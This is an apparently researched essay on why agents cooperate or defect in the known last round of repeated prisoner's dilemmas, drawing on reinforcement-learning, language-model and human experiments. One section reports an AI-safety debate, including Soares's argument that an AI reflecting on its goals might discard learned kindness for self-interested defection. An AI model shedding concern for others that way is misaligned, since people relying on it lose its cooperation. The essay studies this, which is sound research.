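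Errors in deliberation strengthen the habit of cooperating. If deliberation misreads one situation in ten and *s* is 0.8, it gains an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 points by recognising single dilemmas and defecting in them, but loses 0.8 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.24 by defecting on partners the agent would meet again. Deliberating therefore lowers the agent's score even when it carries no penalty. Bear and colleagues also let agents respond intuitively, with no penalty, to an imperfect clue about whether an encounter had a future. When most encounters did, the favoured agents ignored the clue and cooperated anyway. When fewer did and the clue was good enough, they followed it and deliberated to check it. Deliberation could then raise cooperation by correcting a mistaken impulse to defect.

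A small network loses no reward by looking at its inputs, so the nearest equivalent of c(1 − *s*) is the training reward it would gain from learning a separate response. Suppose one training game in a thousand is a single encounter and the rest last ten rounds, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0. Learning to defect in the single encounter earns 2 more points in every thousand games, out of roughly 30,000. A noisy learner could easily miss so small a gain. Defecting in the last round of every ten-round game adds 2 points to every 30, which is much harder to miss. If habit protects cooperation at all, it should do so much better in rare single encounters than in regular final rounds.

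The comparison with deliberation is closer for a language model that can either answer at once or write out its reasoning first. The hypothesis predicts that a model with a cooperative habit will defect more often in one-shot dilemmas when it reasons first. But a general model may have learned that habit from human writing, so this result would be weak evidence about reciprocity that an agent learned from its own payoffs.

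The human evidence is disputed. Rand's meta-analysis covered 67 experiments that pushed people towards intuition or deliberation. According to *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, intuition increased cooperation only where self-interest was always the best option, as the hypothesis predicts. But *Rethinking spontaneous giving* has since found that extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion made people more selfish. Its explanation is that people need a minimum of thought to recognise that a new situation resembles a familiar one, so cooperation might first rise and then fall as thinking time shrinks. In *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, people also cooperated less when a second task occupied them.

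Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal (2019), in *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, studied 1,066 people in Colombia and the United Kingdom. People with more trust cooperated more, but contrary to the researchers' prediction, trust did not make intuitive cooperation more likely. The improved tests in *Is intuition really cooperative?* supported the hypothesis. If the theory is wrong about people, it could still be right about networks, because the calculations do not depend on human psychology, but it would lose its main evidence that learners in the real world behave this way.

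### From a means to an end

An agent can cooperate out of habit, or because it will probably benefit, without caring about its partner. Some AI researchers have also discussed the possibility that an agent that learns to cooperate as a means to an end comes to value cooperation for its own sake. An agent that valued its partner's points highly enough would have no reason to defect even in a known last round.

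Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who opposes this view, gives its fullest statement in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022). On this view, a young artificial mind that grows up among other agents, gaining when it treats them well and losing when it crosses them, may commonly adopt kindness as one of its core goals, as humans partly have. He tentatively attributes pieces of this to Divia Eden, John Wentworth and the advocates of shard theory, which holds that training by reward builds up many context-dependent values in a learner. He grants, as one piece of evidence for the view, that evolution has not made everyone a sociopath, apparently because people can detect partners who do not care about them, and such partners do less well.

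That evidence suggests caring gives an agent an advantage when partners can read its reasoning or judge its motives from its messages, which most repeated-game training doesn't allow. If partners see only an agent's moves, the rewards don't favour caring. They don't penalise it either if training never includes a recognisable ending, so a network that happened to develop this value would keep it.

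Soares replies that adopting some of other agents' goals is only one of many ways to win them as allies. An agent could instead build a reputation for honesty or make its thinking easy to inspect. Even an agent that did adopt others' goals would probably differ from a human in how much weight it gave them, how long it stayed patient and what it counted as cheating. He suspects that human empathy depends on people using the same mental machinery to model others as to model themselves, which an AI might not do.

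He also expects kindness to be unstable once an AI examines its own goals. The AI might be kind when it thinks about a particular person, recommend something quite different when it thinks about game theory in the abstract, and then decide that the game theory is right. This goes further than the deliberation in Bear and Rand's model, because the agent removes the habit instead of overruling it once.

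In the comments on Soares's *Niceness is unnatural*, a reviewer of most of the shard theory posts agrees that kindness will not arise by default, but thinks it might be a stable result that training could reach. The reviewer argues that an agent that already valued altruism, and approved of doing so, would try to avoid resolving its inner conflicts in ways that destroyed that value. In the reviewer's view, the hard part is getting the value to take hold before the agent starts to examine itself. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Soares that it would be a bad idea to look for kind AI through a blind, evolution-like search among agents that gain from cooperating. He distinguishes this from learning within a lifetime, through which he thinks human kindness grows out of innate social drives. If he is right, rewarding a network in repeated dilemmas would not be enough to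 make it kind, because it starts without those drives.

Paul Christiano, also an AI safety researcher, is more optimistic. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* records his view that AI will quite plausibly be at least somewhat nice, as humans are to animals. His claim is about advanced AI in general and does not depend on training in repeated games. These disagreements rest largely on analogies with human minds, and one commenter on Soares's post asked for experiments instead.

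### Reading a stated ending

The strongest objection to all these arguments is that a network can easily read a sentence such as "this is the last round". Ancestral humans never had such a clear signal. Delton and colleagues point out that even laboratory subjects may weigh an experimenter's assurance against other cues, but a network may have no cue besides that sentence.

A network trained on games that hid their endings has never learned how to respond to a last-round signal, even if it can read one. This does not explain cooperation by a language model, which already understands the announcement from its earlier training. If a language model cooperates in an announced last round, it may be treating the announcement as unreliable.

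Developers can control that doubt, because they decide how reliable the announcements are in training. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger and is still cooperating, and the game lasts ten more rounds on average after a false announcement, counting the current one. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, cooperating earns 30 points after a false announcement and defecting earns 14. After a true announcement, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5. Cooperating is therefore the better policy if more than one announcement in nine is false. If every announcement is true, an agent that learns only from its own points will end up defecting when it sees one.

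## The case that last-round play shows what an agent knows, not what it wants

Two agents with the same goal may move differently in the last round if only one of them knows it is the last. To defect on an announced ending, an agent has to notice the announcement and either work out what it implies or have learned the response in training. The arguments so far can therefore be wrong when they take defection as a sign that the agent cooperated earlier to earn later rewards, or cooperation as a sign of a habit or value that no longer depends on those rewards.

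### A reward-seeker without a clock

Suppose an agent wants only its own points and plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat. It sees only the previous round's moves, so its rule cannot depend on the round number. If it always cooperates, it earns 30 points. If it alternates, starting with cooperation, it earns 3 in round 1, 5 in each of the five even-numbered rounds and 0 in the other four, for a total of 28. If it always defects, it earns 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14. Of these three rules, always cooperating earns the most, and an agent that follows it also cooperates in round 10.

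Occasional defection doesn't help. Suppose the agent defects with a small probability e in each round and otherwise cooperates. In rounds 1 to 9, a defection gains 2 points at once and costs 3 in the next round, when tit-for-tat retaliates. In round 10 it gains 2 and costs nothing. The expected total therefore changes by about

9 × (2 − 3)e + 2e = −7e.

The agent would gain by defecting only in round 10, but a rule that cannot distinguish round 10 from the other nine rounds can get that gain only by accepting losses in those nine.

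If a designer adds a round counter to the input and retrains the agent, its best rule becomes to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which earns 32 points. The agent's goal is the same as before, so the defection comes from the new information rather than from a shift from goodwill to opportunism.

Pardo and colleagues showed the same thing with agents trained on a driving problem that has no partner. A car stuck behind a slow queue has to reach an exit nine slots ahead before time runs out, and the only reward is 1 for getting there. Staying in the queue moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 per cent of the time but carries a 10 per cent chance of a collision that ends the episode. With one slot to go and one step left, overtaking is the better choice. The agent that could see the remaining time learned when to take the risk. Agents that could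 not see it learned fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves, which differed from one training run to the next. Someone watching the last few steps might call some of these agents cautious and others reckless, though they all had the same reward.

### Clocks the designer did not install

An agent can sometimes work out the time even without a round counter in its input. It can count rounds, which is enough when games always have the same length, or infer the time from other inputs. Pardo and colleagues mention the distance a simulated robot has covered. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent could use a running score. If it sees a total of 27 points after unbroken mutual cooperation, it must be in round 10. Networks that receive several recent observations at once, or that carry a memory from step to step, can also partly make up for a missing clock.

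Researchers can test whether an agent keeps track of the round without relying on its last move. Many learning agents estimate their remaining return. When Pardo and colleagues trained agents to balance an upright pole for a fixed time, the estimates fell as the limit approached if the agent had a clock and stayed constant if it didn't. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, an agent that knows the round should expect 32 points at the start and 5 at the start of round 10. If an agent's estimates are about the same in both rounds, it probably cooperates in round 10 because it doesn't know that the round is the last. Researchers can also let the game run on to round 20, where an agent that has learned to count rounds will still defect in round 10.

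Experimenters who want to hide the ending from a language model have to consider the same leaks. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), each game lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt includes only the ten most recent ones and a statement that the game will probably continue. The model can't count from the start once the early rounds have dropped out. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) hides less. Its code limits games to ten periods, and the prompt gives the current period but describes the total as unknown. This hides the ending as long as agents remember nothing from earlier games. The paper describes the game as finite for the researcher and indefinite for the agent.

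### Cooperating without working it out

An agent that knows which round is last may still cooperate in it for reasons unrelated to its goals. It may have explored too little in training to discover that defection gives a higher payoff there. A language model may be told that a round is the last and fail to connect this with the payoffs.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, looked for this in a public goods game with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains 0.6 and the contributor loses 0.6. The largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, reciprocated about as strongly as people do. When the others' average contribution rose by one token, its own rose by roughly half a token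 or more. It also contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a chance that the game would continue than when it gave a fixed number of rounds.

But when the prompt marked the final round explicitly, the model kept giving its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. The smaller models did not respond to the horizon. Teo concludes that the large model recalls a response suited to a type of game rather than calculating from its position in the game. This failure is more basic than failing to carry backward induction through several steps, because a player in the last round only has to compare two payoffs.

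Generosity could also explain why a model keeps giving in the last round, but a model that gave purely for the others' sake would have no obvious reason to give less when the game had a fixed length. Teo acknowledges that the tests describe behaviour and cannot reveal the computation behind it. The tests also cover only one family of fairly old models, and Teo expects that larger models may be capable of backward induction.

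Models can also mention a fact and then fail to use it. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, an OpenAI model noted that the game had a 75 per cent chance of ending after any round, but cooperated because this might build trust. Defection was the better choice at those odds, even against grim trigger. A model's stated reasons are therefore only a partial check on what it knows. In the same games, the coders found that 146 of Gemini's 148 explanations showed awareness of the horizon, compared with 3 of the OpenAI model's 10, though ten are too few for a fair comparison.

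In the most striking result on the cooperative side, Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 57 per cent of final rounds. He suggested that the model treats cooperation as an end in itself, but acknowledged that his design could not rule out a simpler explanation, that the model does not apply backward induction to such decisions.

### Defecting without exploiting anyone

Last-round defection has innocent explanations too. The commonest is that the partner defected first. According to Affonso, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected. Suppose that four in ten of its opponents defected in round 9. A model that kept to these two rates and paid no attention to the ending would cooperate in round 10 with probability

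0.6 × 0.928 + 0.4 × 0.045 = 0.575,

almost exactly the rate that Affonso observed. The four in ten is made up, so the match proves nothing about what happened in his games. But it does show that a steep fall from near-universal cooperation could come entirely from provocation.

Another innocent explanation applies mainly to language models. Their training text includes many discussions of the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the words "final round" tend to appear near the word "defect". A model might reproduce that pairing without comparing any payoffs. To test this, a researcher can still announce the final round but swap the payoffs of the two moves, so that "cooperate" earns more whatever the partner does. A model that works from the payoffs will switch to "cooperate".

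Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, tested this swap on first-round moves, with 20 runs in each condition. When the prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo chose "cooperate" every time, both before and after the swap. Some of their explanations recommended tit-for-tat, even though "cooperate" was the selfish move in the swapped game. If these choices were evidence of motive, the models would be generous in one game and exploitative in the other.

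Ong then replaced the familiar story and words with a contest over dollars and the labels X and Y. When the models reasoned before choosing, GPT-4o chose Y, the original defection, in 5 per cent of runs with the standard payoffs and in all runs after the swap. Mistral-Nemo's rate rose from 11 to 75 per cent. The neutral labels evidently made the models respond to the payoffs, but they did not fully hide the game, since GPT-4o worked out in one explanation that Y was the cooperative move.

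Reasoning did not always help. In a version that kept the words "cooperate" and "defect" but did not name the game, GPT-4o adjusted to the swap in 70 per cent of runs when it answered at once, but in only 35 per cent when it reasoned first. It apparently recognised the dilemma and misremembered the payoffs as the usual ones.

### The same game with the ending hidden and known

The basic control is to run the same game twice, once with the ending hidden and once with it known. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher plays 100 ten-round games each way, and the agent cooperates in round 10 in 85 per cent of games with a hidden ending and 55 per cent with a known one. The researcher can then attribute the 30-percentage-point difference to knowledge of the ending, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 18 to 42 points. Without the hidden-ending games, the researcher could not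 separate the effect of knowing the ending from the 15 per cent of games in which the agent defects anyway.

The remaining 55 per cent is still open to interpretation. To narrow it down, the researcher can ask a separate copy of the agent, given the same history, how many rounds remain and which move earns more in this one. Asking the player itself might change its move. Suppose the copy answers correctly in 70 of the 100 known-ending games, and the agent cooperates in 30 of those. In the 30 games where the copy answers incorrectly, the agent cooperates in 25, or 83 per cent, which is close to the rate with a hidden ending. Then 25 of the 55 cooperative moves came from games in which the agent seems not to have understood its situation. Only the other 30 could be evidence that the agent cooperates in spite of what it knows.

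For a language model, the researcher can make the comparison by editing the prompt. A small network cannot use a round counter that it never had in training, so the researcher has to train one group of networks with the counter and another without it, against the same partners.

Hiding the number of rounds does not give a fully neutral baseline. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that when the prompt omits this number, agents in a game between competing firms behave as though they were switching at random between short-term and long-term play, in a way that depends heavily on the model. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) instead compares a known fixed ending with a random one whose odds the agents know, and matches the expected number of rounds so that game length doesn't confound the comparison. Another option is to compare round 10 of a game announced as twenty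 rounds with round 10 of a game announced as ten. In both games the agent knows the horizon and has played nine rounds, and the only difference is whether it will play this partner again.

### Scripted partners and varied prompts

When two live agents play each other, knowing that round 10 is the last can lower cooperation in that round in two ways. The agent may respond differently to the last round, or its partner may defect in round 9 and provoke retaliation. A scripted tit-for-tat partner rules out the second, since it defects only after the agent does. A partner that always cooperates is a worse choice because a reward-seeking agent may defect against it from round 1, in which case knowing the ending can't lower cooperation any further.

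The way a prompt is written can matter more than any of this. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 play ten-round dilemmas with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, running each condition 30 times. Every prompt described the player as strategic and out to maximise its payoff, and the prompts differed only in whether they gave this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two copies of the model played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted list than with the paragraph.

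Against a partner that always cooperated, the players with a table earned 2.00 points per round more than those with prose. This is the largest gap possible, since a player can average only between 3 and 5 points against such a partner. It means the model defected in practically every round with the table and cooperated in practically every round with prose. These figures cover whole games, not the last round in particular, but there is no obvious reason why the layout would not affect round 10 too.

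The same change of layout moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 77 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 36 and DeepSeek V3.2 by about 1. Describing the game in moral terms raised cooperation, while changing how the prompt presented past moves made little difference. Ye and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable alternatives for the features most relevant to the claim, and testing several models before generalizing about language models. By that standard, an experiment with one prompt and one model can support a claim about that model's response to that prompt.

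### How two researchers corrected their own study

Pechon-Elkins and Chun first scored their models against backward induction without telling them when the game would end, and so mistook missing knowledge for strategy. In their first release, *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (2026), they argued from the models' cooperation rate of about 70 per cent that a player must model its opponent's willingness to cooperate in order to keep cooperating against the rational prediction. But tit-for-tat is a sensible choice in a game with no known end, and it requires knowing only the opponent's last move.

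The first release also listed sudden defection near the end as a characteristic failure of the models, strongest in Claude Haiku. But a player that doesn't know when a game ends cannot be reacting to the ending unless it guesses the length correctly.

A cap on answer length made one model's defections look strategic. The first release scored how closely each model's choices followed its payoffs, with 0 for random play. In the dilemma, Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 1.10 and the other six models scored about 0.01. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later checked the raw transcripts and found that 78 per cent of Kimi K2's answers in this game were empty because its hidden reasoning had used up the 1,024 tokens allowed. The software had recorded each blank as a defection. Defecting by default against cooperative opponents earned Kimi K2 high scores, and the first release credited it with "strategic defection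 timing", a claim the corrected version retracts.

In the test of prompt wording, a missing data field led the first release to report wrongly that Claude Haiku stopped bluffing entirely in another game when the narrative was removed from the prompt. In the corrected data, removing the narrative left Claude Haiku's bluffing unchanged and multiplied GPT-4o mini's by eight, though there were only ten games per wording. The corrected paper leaves tests with scripted partners to future work.

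### What each pattern permits one to infer

A last-round move can count as evidence of motive despite the many alternative explanations. Each explanation predicts a different result under some control, so a researcher can rule them out one at a time.

| Round 10, ending hidden | Round 10, ending known | Further result | Permitted inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | The agent fails the comprehension check | None about motive |
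| Cooperates | Cooperates | It passes the check, and rewording changes nothing | Later rounds do not explain its cooperation; habit, principle and concern for the partner all remain possible |
| Cooperates | Defects | The scripted partner has cooperated throughout, and the agent follows the payoffs when they are swapped | Its earlier cooperation depended at least partly on later rounds |
| Cooperates | Defects | It still picks the move called "defect" after the swap | It has probably learned to associate the announcement with that word |
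| Cooperates | Defects | It defects only against live partners that defected in round 9 | It reciprocates; its own response to the ending is unknown |
| Defects | Defects | It defects against cooperators in earlier rounds too | It cooperates little in general, so there is no endgame effect to explain |
| Either | Either | The result reverses when the prompt changes | The finding holds only for that prompt |

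Defection is easier to interpret than cooperation. If an agent defects on a cooperative scripted partner when the ending is known, cooperates when the ending is hidden, and follows the payoffs when they change, its behaviour is hard to explain unless it responds to its own reward. Cooperation has more possible causes, and the comprehension check rules out only some of them.

A researcher can separate habit from concern for the partner by varying T, the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, in the last round. T has been 5 so far. Suppose an agent values each of its partner's points at a fraction w of its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth T, so the agent should cooperate as long as T is no more than 3 + 3w. If it values the partner's points as highly as its own, it should defect once T rises above 6. An agent with a fixed habit would still cooperate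 at 10 or 50.

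## How people play known last rounds

People are the best-studied players of games with a known last round. Experimenters tell them the number of rounds, pay them according to their points, and often have them play several games in a row against new partners, which gives them something like training. Their choices are a benchmark for artificial agents. These choices also bear directly on the three views, because people come to the laboratory with habits and values and do not always see at first what the ending implies.

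### Learning to cooperate, then learning to stop

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld play 25 supergames (repeated games) of ten rounds each. Each student kept the same anonymous partner throughout a game and changed partners between games. In each round, students chose a "high price" or a "low price". If both chose the high price, each earned 60 pfennigs, and if both chose the low price, each earned 10. If only one chose the low price, that student earned 145 and the partner lost 50. The students sat in separate rooms, gave their decisions over an intercom, and wrote down a reason for each one.

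In the first game, only 2 of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least the first four rounds and then, after either player defected, both defected in every remaining round. In the last five games, 96 per cent of pairs followed this pattern. The students first learned to cooperate and only later learned that defecting near the end was profitable. Selten and Stoecker count this against the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, in which players should cooperate early and defect late from their first game.

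Once the students had settled into the pattern, they planned on average to defect earlier as they played more games. Selten and Stoecker worked out the round in which each student intended to defect, counting it as 11 for a student who didn't intend to. If the partner had defected first, Selten and Stoecker relied on the student's written reasons and stated expectations. The average intended round fell from 9.2 in the thirteenth game to 7.4 in the twenty-fifth, or about one round for every seven games. The students played in six separate groups, whose averages in the last game ranged from 5.5 to 9.0.

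Selten and Stoecker explain the drift with a learning rule that involves no reasoning about the partner's thinking. A student whose partner defects first moves their own planned defection one round earlier with probability α. If both defect in the same round, each moves it one round earlier with probability β. A student who defects first moves it one round later with probability γ, because the partner might have gone on cooperating.

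When this rule was run on a large imaginary population that began by cooperating to the end, a tiny change in one parameter changed the outcome. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.4, defection stayed almost entirely within the last three rounds if α was 0.264, but moved to the first three if α was 0.265. In a small group, the latest planned defection can never move later, so cooperation eventually disappears if every member sometimes plans to defect earlier after a partner's defection.

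Three of the 35 students always intended to cooperate through round 10 unless their partner defected. They wrote in their notes that they did so on principle.

### Partners and strangers

The Bielefeld students always kept the same partner for ten rounds, so their results don't show how much of their cooperation depended on that. Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied whether people kept the same partner. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel describe the design in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Everyone made 200 choices. In the Partners condition, people played twenty ten-round games, keeping one partner throughout each game. In the Strangers condition, they changed partners after every choice, so they played 200 one-shot games. Two other conditions were like Partners, except that the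 partner might be a computer program playing tit-for-tat, with probability one half in one condition and one in a thousand in the other.

By the end of the session, more than 60 per cent of players in every condition except Strangers cooperated in round 1, and more than half cooperated for at least six rounds. Fewer than 10 per cent cooperated in round 10. In the Strangers condition, cooperation was below 30 per cent over the last ten choices. People cooperated most when the partner was most likely to be the program, as the reputation model predicts.

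Over the whole session, cooperation in the final two rounds was about the same in most conditions. Playing nine rounds with the same partner therefore seems to have created little goodwill that lasted into the final round. Strangers still cooperated some of the time, though, and Andreoni and Miller attribute part of what they observed to "homemade altruism", a tendency to cooperate that people bring to the experiment.

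### Two lessons at once

Andreoni and Miller also reported a trend that seems to contradict the one from Bielefeld. In the Partners condition, the first defection came later as players gained experience, on average in round 1.5 of the first game and round 5.5 of the last.

The payoffs can't explain this, because they were similar in the two experiments. On a scale where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator was 1.7 in Bielefeld and 1.67 in the American experiment, and the loss from being exploited was 1.2 and 1.33 respectively. Both games lasted ten rounds.

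For *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed the raw data of five earlier experiments with 340 people, including this one, and ran a new experiment. They found that people gradually come to use threshold strategies. A player with a threshold of 5 cooperates for four rounds and defects from round 5 on, or sooner if the partner defects. In the earlier experiments, threshold strategies fitted 52 per cent of play in the first game and 79 per cent in the last.

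Beginners sometimes defect out of confusion and then return to cooperation. As they stop doing this, their first defection comes later on average. Suppose a player plans to defect from round 5 but mistakenly defects in round 1 in four of her first ten games. Her first defection then comes in round 3.4 on average (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1). Once she stops making this mistake, the average rises to 5, though her plan has not changed. She is also learning that she earns more by defecting a round before her partner, which lowers the average. Andreoni and Miller's average reflects both kinds of learning, whereas the Bielefeld figures start at the thirteenth game, when most students were no longer defecting out of confusion.

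In the new experiment, New York University undergraduates played 20 or 30 games against changing partners. In one group, which played eight-round games with a weak temptation to defect, cooperation in round 1 rose to nearly 90 per cent and was not falling after 30 games. But when cooperation survived the first round, the round in which it most often broke down came one round earlier with every ten games.

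Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each person and simulated 1,000 games to see where this would lead. In the same eight-round condition, simulated players still cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time in round 1, but only 20 per cent in round 4 and 1 per cent in round 8. In the other three conditions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent.

Two of the studies that Embrey and colleagues review suggest how people learn to defect late. Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) made the payoffs random without changing their averages, and people were slower to learn both to cooperate early and to defect late, as one would expect if they were learning from reward. Kagel and McGee (2016) had teams of two discuss each move. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect and to defect one round earlier, but they did not allow for their opponents thinking the same way. If people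 reason only one step ahead, cooperation will unravel slowly from game to game.

### What moves cooperation in the first round

In theory, neither the payoffs nor the length of a game with a known ending should affect round 1. In practice both have a large effect. Embrey and colleagues explain this by asking how confident a player must be in the partner before cooperation is worth the risk. Suppose the partner plays either grim trigger or constant defection, and the player chooses between the same two. Write g for the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator and ℓ for the loss from being exploited, on the scale where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. In a game of H rounds, cooperating is better if the probability that the partner plays grim trigger exceeds

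ℓ / (H − 1 + ℓ − g).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1 and ℓ is 1/2, so the required probability is 1/17 for ten rounds and 1/5 for four. The required probability is lower in longer games, as it was with the tit-for-tat partners considered earlier.

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs in their experiment so that two quite different games would require the same confidence.

| Temptation | Rounds | Required probability | Round-1 cooperation, games 1–15 | Round-1 cooperation, games 16–30 |
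|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Strong | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Weak | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Weak | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

The two middle rows did not differ significantly, although the eight-round game takes twice as many steps of backward induction to solve. Economists had often assumed that people cooperate more in longer games because they can't reason back that far. These results suggest that people cooperate more because future rounds are worth more to them. A learner that doesn't use backward induction would behave the same way.

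### Fixed and random endings

*Cooperation under the shadow of the future* (Dal Bó, 2002) compared games that ended at random with games that had a fixed number of rounds. Embrey and colleagues, summarising the version published in 2005, report that the fixed games were as long as the random games were on average, and that people cooperated much more in round 1 when the ending was random. Since the expected length was the same, the difference has to come from knowing when the game would end.

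A random game that averages four rounds has a continuation probability of 3/4. With either set of payoffs in Dal Bó's fixed games, grim trigger could sustain cooperation at any continuation probability above 0.54. In his fixed four-round games, cooperation in round 1 fell from around 40 per cent to about a third within ten games.

Beginners may not respond to whether a game has a known end. Reuben and Suetens (2011), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, report that Normann and Wallace, who studied termination rules, found similar cooperation rates in finite and indefinite games among inexperienced players. They add that Engle-Warnick and Slonim found the same in a repeated trust game, but that a gap appeared once people had experience. People evidently understand the words "four rounds" from the start but need some experience of last rounds before the information changes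 how they play, which supports the view that last-round play depends on what a player knows how to use. Embrey and colleagues note that people in Normann and Wallace's study also tended to cooperate more when the horizon was longer.

### How many people cooperate in the last round

Some 2026 research on language models uses a figure of 10 to 20 per cent for human cooperation in the last round, once it has settled. This figure can be checked against the five experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed: Andreoni and Miller; Dal Bó; Bereby-Meyer and Roth; Friedman and Oprea; and Cooper and colleagues. Where an experiment used several sets of payoffs, the table gives the range.

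| Experiment | Rounds | Games played | Round 1, first game | Round 1, last game | Last round, first game | Last round, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | 2 | 5–10 | 18–32% | 13–14% | 10–17% | 5–11% |
| Dal Bó | 4 | 5–10 | 37–44% | 32–34% | 20–25% | 8–12% |
| Friedman and Oprea | 8 | 8 | 43–50% | 63–87% | 23–37% | 3–23% |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 10 | 20 | 61% | 93% | 22% | 7% |
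| Andreoni and Miller | 10 | 20 | 36% | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 10 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 20% | 27% |

Across eleven cases, counting each set of payoffs separately, the median rate of last-round cooperation fell from 22 per cent in the first game to 7 per cent in the last. Seven of the eleven final rates were below 10 per cent, two were between 10 and 20 per cent, and two were higher. Of the two higher rates, the 27 per cent comes from people who had played only one game before, and the 23 per cent comes from the payoffs with the smallest temptation to defect that Friedman and Oprea tried. In the New York experiment, which gave people the most practice, last-round cooperation averaged 8.0 per cent over the first fifteen games and 3.6 per cent over the rest, and every condition ended at or below 4 per cent.

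The range of 10 to 20 per cent therefore describes people with little experience, and even they often cooperate a little more than that. For experienced players, a better benchmark is 3 to 10 per cent. It isn't obvious which range to compare a language model with, because a model that plays each game with no memory of earlier ones resembles a beginner, but its training data includes a great deal of text about the game.

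Both figures also understate how many people would be willing to cooperate in the last round, because many have already met a defection and stopped cooperating. Suppose a share s of people never defect first, and everyone else defects before the last round. A pair then cooperates in the last round only if both partners belong to that share, so the last-round cooperation rate is s². If everyone else waits until the last round to defect, the rate is s. A rate of 3.6 per cent is compatible with any share of willing cooperators from about 4 to 19 per cent.

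### Choosing in advance for the last round

To find out who is willing to cooperate in a known last round, an experimenter has to observe how people respond when their partner is certain to cooperate in that round. Reuben and Suetens found a way to do this.

Pairs of people at Tilburg University played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one person moved first. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.6. In the main condition, both players chose their moves before learning whether the current round was the last. The first mover made one choice for a continuing round and one for a last round. For each kind of round, the second mover chose one response to cooperation and one to defection. The experimenters then revealed which kind of round it was and carried out the matching choices. Players learned what their partner had done but not what the partner would have done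 otherwise.

A second mover who is asked how they would respond to cooperation in the last round doesn't have to guess what their partner will do. Comparing that answer with the same person's answer for a continuing round shows whether the prospect of more rounds makes a difference.

Each player got 22 points for mutual cooperation and 15 for mutual defection. If only one cooperated, the cooperator got 10 and the defector got 33. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability is at least 11/18, or 0.61. Reuben and Suetens set the probability just below this, so players would have had no reason to cooperate if they were all purely self-interested and knew this about each other. Self-interested players would have a reason if they thought that some partners reciprocate even in a last round. If more than 2.8 per cent of first movers do so, a second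 mover does better by cooperating until the last round than by always defecting.

The second movers' plans divided as follows.

| Plan | In a continuing round | In the last round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 44% |
| Reputation building | Copy the first mover | Defect | 33% |
| Strong reciprocity | Copy the first mover | Copy the first mover | 6% |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | 5% |
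| Other | | | 13% |

Reputation builders made 57 per cent of second movers' cooperative moves, and strong reciprocators made 14 per cent. Reputation building earned almost as much as constant defection, 48.0 points against 48.1.

In all, 21 per cent of second movers' plans called for cooperating with a cooperator in the last round. About a third of these also called for defecting on a cooperator in a continuing round, which is hard to explain as loyalty or self-interest and may reflect confusion. Of all plans, 48 per cent called for cooperating with a cooperator in a continuing round, but only 14 per cent did so in both a continuing round and the last one. So about 71 per cent of the people who reciprocated in a continuing round stopped doing so in the last round.

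Cooperation by first and second movers together fell from 48 per cent in continuing rounds to 15 per cent in the last round. Reuben and Suetens attributed a drop of 32.9 percentage points, measured over the pairs that actually met, to three causes. First movers who defected because they expected the second mover to defect account for 18.6 points. Second movers who had cooperated only for the sake of later rounds account for 13.6, and second movers who retaliated against a first mover's defection account for less than 1. Most second movers who had been cooperating did intend to defect, so the first movers' fears were justified.

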